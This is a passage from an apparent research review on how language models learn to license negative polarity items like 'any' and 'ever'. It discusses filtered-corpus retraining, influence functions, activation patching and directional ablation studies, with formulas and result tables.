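The "only" filter was one of the exceptions. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), Jumelet's doctoral thesis, which includes this study, reports that accuracy dropped 6.9 points for LSTMs and 29.3 for transformers. Transformers trained on the full text score about 83% on these pairs, so the filter must have brought them close to chance, even though it removed fewer than one sentence in a thousand. A filter for subject-verb agreement had the opposite result, with a drop of 23.2 points for LSTMs and 7.9 for transformers, so the "only" result doesn't mean that transformers are worse at generalizing overall.

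Accuracy can also understate a filter's effect. Patil and colleagues found that filtering generally brought the log-probabilities of the two sentences closer together. If a model trained on the unfiltered data gave the acceptable sentence a much higher probability, filtering could remove most of that difference and the model's result would still count as correct. A small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that direct evidence was unimportant.

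### Finding the sentences that matter

These studies show that indirect evidence exists, but not which sentences provide it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for them with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's behavior would change if one training sentence counted slightly more. For each training sentence, they computed:

```
rᵢ = (q · B gᵢ) / √(gᵢ · B gᵢ)
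```

gᵢ describes how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect its prediction error on sentence i, and q describes how the same change would affect its error on BLiMP's minimal pairs. B corrects for how these errors interact across parameters. If rᵢ is high, changes that help the model predict sentence i also help it prefer the acceptable sentence in a pair. The denominator keeps sentences with very large gradients from dominating the ranking.

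For each of Patil and colleagues' 15 constructions, they took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that didn't match the filter. They removed these from the text, left the direct evidence in, and trained new transformers. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency instead. They tested the models on pairs they hadn't used to select the sentences.

| NPI construction | Full text | Without random sentences | Without influential sentences |
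|---|---|---|---|
| "only" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% |
| sentential negation | 76.9% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| simple questions | 31.0% | 33.0% | 3.7% |

The models depended heavily on the removed sentences, but perhaps not for their knowledge of NPIs. For "only", the influential sentences contain the word "only" more often than the random ones do. Removing many of them would make "only" less probable, which would lower the probability of "Only Bill would ever complain" relative to the version with "Even". Dai and colleagues warn that removal may just shift preferences for BLiMP's sentence templates when a model hasn't learned the construction well. Scores as low as 3.7% support this worry, because they mean that something other than NPI licensing determines which sentence the model finds more probable. Measuring the probability of "ever" alone would distinguish the two explanations.

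The researchers also grouped the 15 constructions by how many influential sentences they share. Agreement and reflexive constructions formed their own groups, but the three NPI constructions did not. Sentential negation grouped with sentences like "There aren't many lights", possibly because both involve negation. This grouping fits a chain of local similarities better than a single category of licensing environments, although the LSTM results came from different models and a different method.

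Direct tests are necessary because intuitions about which sentences matter can be wrong. Some linguists think that learners come to avoid "\*She disappeared the rabbit" through exposure to sentences like "She made the rabbit disappear". *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) reports that removing such sentences from training text made models avoid the error more.

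### How little text is enough

Güven and colleagues tested saved versions of seven models, each trained on a different language. Each model made ten passes through text equivalent to about 20 million English words. For every language except Turkish, accuracy on NPI pairs had stabilized by the fifth saved version, and all seven models ended well above chance. Models can therefore learn the most common NPI patterns without a huge amount of text. But most of these pairs only test whether a licensor is present, so the result provides little evidence about whether the models learned scope.

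The Turkish model rose above chance only at the fourth saved version and ended at 75.5%. Güven and colleagues suspect the cause is how the model splits words into tokens, rather than Turkish NPIs themselves, which follow very regular rules. That may explain the small Goldfish model's trouble with Turkish, but the late-learning model gives the negative ending its own token, splitting "duymadı" ("didn't hear") into "duy" and "madı". It may instead have difficulty because Turkish negation combines with many different endings, and the model has to learn that each resulting token is negative.

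### The limits of retraining

Filtered-corpus training takes a lot of computing time because every new question requires new models. Jumelet and colleagues trained 37 LSTMs for about 40 hours each. Dai and colleagues trained 275 transformers, which took about 5,700 hours on high-end processors, even though each model had only 67 million parameters. Few studies have used much more text. In a talk, Warstadt (2023) described 48 models trained on filtered and unfiltered text of up to a billion words, but that experiment was about how English forms questions.

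Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that the same training data tends to affect small and large models in similar ways, but also that the training sentences that most influence larger models share less vocabulary with the test sentences. A larger model might therefore generalize to an environment removed from its training data by learning from less similar sentences.

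Imperfect filters also become a bigger problem as the training text grows. In the Wikipedia corpus, simple questions with an NPI make up one sentence in 10,000. At the same rate, a trillion words would contain roughly three million. A filter that caught 99% would leave about 30,000, which is more than the Wikipedia corpus contains for any of the nine environments. Even if someone could afford to retrain a current model on filtered text, its success on those questions would not show that it had learned without direct evidence.

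## Changing a model's internal activations

Retraining a current model on filtered text may be impractical, but researchers can change what a trained model computes while it processes a sentence. This can also show whether the model uses the information that classifiers find in its hidden states, which classifiers alone cannot show. If changing part of the hidden states lowers the probability of "any", the prediction must have depended on that part.

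### Patching one pair of sentences

An activation is any number or vector that a network computes on the way to its output. Activation patching replaces an activation computed for one sentence with the corresponding activation computed for another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for it, including interchange intervention and causal tracing.

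For example, "No student has liked" can continue with "any", while "The student has liked" can continue with "some" but not "any". The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on both beginnings, store the activations and record the probability of "any" after each.
2. Run "No student has liked" again, but replace one activation with the stored one from "The student has liked". The model computes everything after that point as usual.
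3. Do the same in the other direction.

The test shows different things depending on which activation is patched. In a transformer, each word has its own hidden state, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads add information from other words, and MLP blocks add the output of a small network that processes each word's state separately. Patching a hidden state shows whether the information about "no" is at that word and layer, while patching the output of one head shows whether that head helped move it there.

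Patching the first word before the first layer turns one sentence into the other, so the effect is complete. Patching the last word, "liked", after the last layer also has a complete effect, because the prediction depends on that state alone. Patching at the words and layers in between shows how the information gets from the first word to the last.

Kumon and Yanaka measure the effect with a log-odds score in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*. For this pair it is:

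```
score = log [ P(any | No ...) / P_patched(any | No ...) ]
      + log [ P_patched(any | The ...) / P(any | The ...) ]
```

The first term measures how much the patch lowers the probability of "any" after "No student has liked". The second measures how much the reverse patch raises it after "The student has liked". The table shows invented probabilities, with scores in natural logarithms.

| Patch | P(any) after "No student has liked" | P(any) after "The student has liked" | Score |
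|---|---|---|---|
| no effect | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |
| partial effect | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.77 |
| complete exchange | 0.01 | 0.08 | 4.16 |

A high score means that replacing the activation was enough to change the prediction. According to *PatchLens* (2026), a score near zero means that the relevant information was elsewhere. The information may also have been in several places, so that replacing one copy made no difference.

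A complete exchange scores exactly twice the original difference in log probability. If a model barely distinguishes "if" from "while" when predicting "any", even a complete exchange will score low. The location of the high scores in the network is therefore a better basis for comparing licensing environments than their size. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric, or the way researchers construct the second input, could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

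### How "no" reaches "any"

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) includes four NPI tasks among its 29 tests of methods for changing activations. One task uses pairs such as "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown any" and "The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown some". Another changes the relative clause to "that the taxi driver has helped", and the other two use "ever" and "never" instead of "any" and "some". The researchers tested Pythia, a family of open models whose developers also released versions saved during training.

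Their original version of the score above measures how far a patch shifts the odds between "any" and "some" in the same sentence. Like a difference-in-differences, it can be high even if only the probability of "some" has changed. The control word for "ever" is "never", which is odd after "No consultant has" because it adds a second negation, so part of the effect for "ever" may have nothing to do with NPIs.

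In the one-billion-parameter version of Pythia, the information passed through several words on its way to the end of the sentence. Patching had its largest effects at "that" in early layers, at the main clause's "has" in middle layers and at the main verb in later layers. The model learned this route in stages. After 1,000 training steps, information went more or less directly from the first word to the main verb. "Has" became important by step 2,000 and "that" by step 3,000.

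Arora and colleagues also tested whether a single direction in the hidden state carries the effect. Let b be the hidden state in one sentence, s the matching state in the other, and a a direction of length 1. The patch exchanges only the part of the state that lies along a:

```
b_new = b + (s · a − b · a) a
```

Researchers have used several methods to find a direction in the model's activations. One subtracts the average activation after "The" from the average after "No", and another uses the weights of a linear classifier. A third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains the direction to make the patched model produce the other sentence's word.

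They also measured selectivity to check how much of the effect comes from the training. The control task replaced the real correct answers with "dog" and "give". The table gives results for Pythia 1B on the pairs with "that has helped the taxi driver". These results use the best position in each layer and are averaged over layers.

| What the patch exchanges | Score, "any" | Score, "ever" | Selectivity, "any" | Selectivity, "ever" |
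|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole hidden state | 4.41 | 7.00 | 4.83 | 7.00 |
| difference between averages | 4.33 | 7.09 | 4.62 | 7.08 |
| classifier's direction | 4.33 | 7.14 | 4.63 | 7.12 |
| DAS direction | 10.51 | 14.09 | 3.32 | 2.02 |
| random direction | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The classifier's direction has almost as much effect as the whole hidden state, so for "no", a classifier can find the information that the model uses. The DAS result is suspicious because one direction has about twice the effect of the whole state. That direction can't transfer more information than the state contains, so it must be changing the output in some other way. DAS also found an effect in an untrained model, which could not have had a licensing mechanism.

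*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a way to test for this problem. The researchers add an artificial pathway to a model, such as extra input to a neuron that strongly affects the answer. If an intervention works with the pathway on but its result reverses with the pathway off, the intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Their tests cover agreement and pronouns, but the same check would work for "any".

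The CausalGym pairs can't show whether the route through "that" respects scope, because none of them has a distractor, such as the "no" in "The consultant that has helped no taxi driver". They also can't show whether "no" and "if" depend on the same mechanism, because they use only one licensor.

### Eight environments, but no common pattern

Kumon and Yanaka tested the second question in April 2026. They patched hidden states, attention heads and MLP blocks in eight licensing environments, using "any" and "ever". The table shows one example of each, with agreement errors corrected.

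| Environment | Beginning of the sentence |
|---|---|
| conditional | The host will sleep if / while the guest eats |
| "no" | No / The student has liked |
| "only" before the subject | Only / Even the boys have |
| quantifier | These are all / some of the students who showed |
| embedded question | The senators wonder whether / know that the man has found |
| simple question | Has the actor sold / The actor sold |
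| superlative | This is the fastest / fast kid that had liked |
| "the only" | They are the only / upset teachers that make |

For comparison, they tested seven constructions with filler-gap dependencies. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the filler "who" is understood as the object of "liked", which leaves a gap after the verb. They tested Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion. The NPI results are for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

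Across the filler-gap constructions, the same three attention heads in Pythia 1B had large effects on the prediction at the verb: heads 5 and 6 in layer 7, and head 2 in layer 9, counting from zero. A control task about capital cities showed a different pattern. The three heads also had high scores on 20 naturally occurring sentences with embedded questions. The larger Pythia models and both Gemma models also had a shared mechanism for filler-gap sentences.

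The NPI environments had no such pattern. With "no", some of the important attention outputs came from earlier layers, so the information reached the last word sooner. The most important attention and MLP outputs at the last word also differed between conditionals and superlatives. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that each NPI construction combines structure and meaning differently.

That may be right, but the comparison favored the filler-gap constructions. All seven end with an article, a noun and a verb after the filler, whereas the NPI sentences vary much more. "Only the boys have" ends in an auxiliary right after the subject, while "These are all of the students who showed" ends inside a relative clause. The model might pass information through these sentences differently even if it used the same rule for all of them.

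The filler-gap and NPI scores are also calculated differently. For filler-gap sentences, Kumon and Yanaka used both members of each pair as the starting sentence. They show that this makes their score equivalent to the original one, which includes a control word. For NPIs, they measured only the probability of "any" or "ever", because a licensor should affect the NPI whatever the alternative is. A head that made all determiners more probable after "if" would therefore score well despite having nothing to do with licensing. Effects like this could make the environments look more different than they are.

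Another of their experiments suggests that some of the same attention heads help process NPIs and other constructions. Multiplying the output of the three filler-gap heads by up to 1.5 generally improved or maintained accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap pairs, and also improved accuracy on pairs about NPIs, binding and quantifiers. Kumon and Yanaka suspect that the heads track sentence structure in general. If so, different licensing environments may share a mechanism for scope even though each licensor influences "any" through its own pathway.

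### A trained method that fails on new sentences

*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) reports that an earlier study used DAS to find a representation shared by seven filler-gap constructions in Pythia 6.9B. Its effects were stronger when the two sentences matched in animacy (both about people or both about things), which suggests that the direction was partly tied to the kinds of words in the sentences.

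Kumon and Yanaka tested how far such directions generalize. They trained DAS on all but one of the filler-gap constructions and tested it on the one left out. One test set used the training vocabulary, and the other used entirely new words and a different sentence template. DAS failed to generalize to the second set, while ordinary patching, which has nothing to train, gave similar results on both. The new words, the new template, or both could have caused the failure, since the second set changed them together. DAS did somewhat better when they applied it to individual attention heads.

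These results are for filler-gap sentences, but the same precaution is needed when using DAS to look for a common NPI direction. A direction that works only for the training words could be mistaken for a shared mechanism, and if it failed in a new environment, that failure would be equally hard to interpret.

### Removing a licensing direction

Tang used a simpler method, directional ablation, to test whether English and Mandarin licensing depend on the same direction. The direction comes from averages, so training can't fit it to the desired output. At each layer, Tang took the hidden state just before the object, as in "Tom didn't buy", and computed:

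```
d = mean(h in licensing contexts) − mean(h in other contexts)
u = d / |d|
h_new = h − (h · u) u
```

The licensing contexts were negation, yes-no questions and conditionals. The non-licensing contexts were plain statements and statements with adverbs such as "already" or "secretly". The last line removes the part of the hidden state along u. Tang applied it at every word and layer, with a separate direction for each layer.

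The removal share measures how much of the licensing effect disappears. It uses the difference-in-differences (DiD), the effect of a context on "any" relative to "those things":

```
R = 1 − DiD after ablation / DiD before ablation
```

An R of 1 means the effect is gone, and an R of 0 means it is unchanged. Values above 1 mean the effect has reversed, and values below 0 mean it has grown. Removing any direction may do some damage, so Tang repeated the ablation with 20 random directions and counted an effect only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the random results. This standard is fairly easy to meet because a random direction is unlikely to match anything the model uses. A stricter test would use a direction from an unrelated contrast, such as sentences with and without an adverb.

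The English direction reduced the effect of English negation on "any" in all 11 models, with an R of 0.21 to 0.76. In 8 of them it also reduced the combined effect of "only", "the first to" and "regret", although Tang had used none of these to compute the direction. But it reduced the effect of Mandarin negation on "shénme" in only 4 models.

Tang concludes that the English direction doesn't reliably affect Mandarin licensing. However, the test is informative only if the same method can find a Mandarin direction that affects Mandarin licensing. In four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, removing the Mandarin direction had no detectable effect on Mandarin licensing, so the failure of the English direction in those models is uninformative. The table shows R for negation in the other seven models.

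| Model | English direction, English negation | English direction, Mandarin negation | Random threshold, Mandarin | Mandarin direction, Mandarin negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.58 | −0.15 | 0.29 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, base | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
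| GLM-4 9B | 0.76 | −0.21 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 0.72 | 2.41 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

All four models in which the English direction affected Mandarin negation are in this table, so the share is four out of seven rather than four out of eleven. Two of the seven results are very close to the threshold, one on each side. In three models, ablating the English direction removed more of the Mandarin effect than of the English one. In Yi, the ablation reversed the effect instead of just removing it, so its 2.41 is a reason not to read these figures too literally.

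The results for Mandarin adverbs such as "perhaps" give more support for separate systems. If one signal handled both languages, the English direction should remove the effects of Mandarin negation and of these adverbs to a similar degree. Only the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B met Tang's criteria for this similarity.

Tang also added the directions to plain statements. The English direction raised the probability of "any" more than random directions did in 10 models, and the Mandarin direction did the same in 9. Tang suggests that the two directions share a general component, such as negation, that "any" is sensitive to. Neither direction had much effect on "shénme".

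A shared component would fit with the results of *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*. Nguyen and colleagues computed a direction from English sentences with and without "not". Adding it while a model translated Vietnamese, French or Chinese sentences often made the translations negative, and subtracting it removed negation. Across six models and four source languages, including English, adding the direction introduced negation in 48% to 100% of cases, and subtracting it removed negation in 77% to 99%. Random directions typically had no effect.

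A model can therefore represent negation similarly in two languages and still use it differently to predict indefinites. The interventions also differed in strength. Nguyen and colleagues added or subtracted two to six times the average activation difference between negative and positive sentences, while Tang's ablation only removed what was already present in the activations.

### Does the evidence rule out a single signal?

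Kumon and Yanaka present their results as evidence against a single mechanism such as the one Jumelet and colleagues proposed after their classifier found a common monotonicity signal in LSTMs. But the two studies measured different things, since Jumelet and colleagues looked at what the last hidden state contains and Kumon and Yanaka looked at which components put information there.

Both findings can be right. Suppose one attention head adds the vector 2u to the hidden state after "no", and another head in a different layer adds 2u after "if". A classifier would find one direction even though patching would find two heads. Kumon and Yanaka themselves argue that studies of hidden states can miss differences between the components that produce them.

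In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven models. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they found the 1% of hidden-state numbers (units) that responded most differently to the acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Different kinds of agreement shared many of these units, but several other categories shared few, so a lack of shared components is not unique to NPIs. They also caution that looking at individual units can miss a direction spread across many of them.

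However, a common direction in the last layer is weak evidence for a single mechanism, because even eight unrelated mechanisms would have to change the final hidden state in a way that aligns with the output weights for "any". Jumelet and colleagues looked only at that layer, so the signals may not share a direction in earlier layers.

Tang's result for "only", "the first to" and "regret" is better evidence of a common signal in English, because it comes from an intervention and Tang computed the direction without using these contexts. But it has a similar weakness. Tang removed the direction at every layer, including the last ones, where it probably points toward the output weights for "any". Removing it there could weaken every licensor's effect, whatever happened in earlier layers.

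The studies also used different models and sentences, and a small LSTM might have a single signal even if Pythia 1B does not. So they conflict only if the claim is that one set of components detects every licensor, which Jumelet and colleagues did not test.

### An experiment that would decide

To settle the question, researchers would have to look for shared components and shared directions in the same model, using the same sentences. The sentences should end in the same words, so that the template can't cause differences in the route. For instance, "if / while", "wonder whether / know that", "doubt / think that" and "only / even" can all come before "the student has bought".

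The researchers would first patch each attention head to find which ones matter for each licensor. They would then compute a direction from the "if" sentences at each layer and swap the hidden state's component along that direction in the "doubt" sentences. If the model uses one signal for both licensors, swapping in the middle layers, as well as near the output, should change the probability of "any". The score should include several control words, such as "some" and "the", and the test sentences should use new vocabulary.

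| | Directions work across licensors from the middle layers | Directions work across licensors only near the output |
|---|---|---|
| Same heads for all licensors | one mechanism | shared heads that carry separate signals |
| Different heads | several routes to one signal | separate mechanisms |

If the directions work across licensors from the middle layers, the restriction of "most" could again help show whether they represent monotonicity or just that "any" can occur. If the model uses the same signal for inference, removing the direction should also change its judgments about whether "Bill didn't buy a book" entails "Bill didn't buy a novel".
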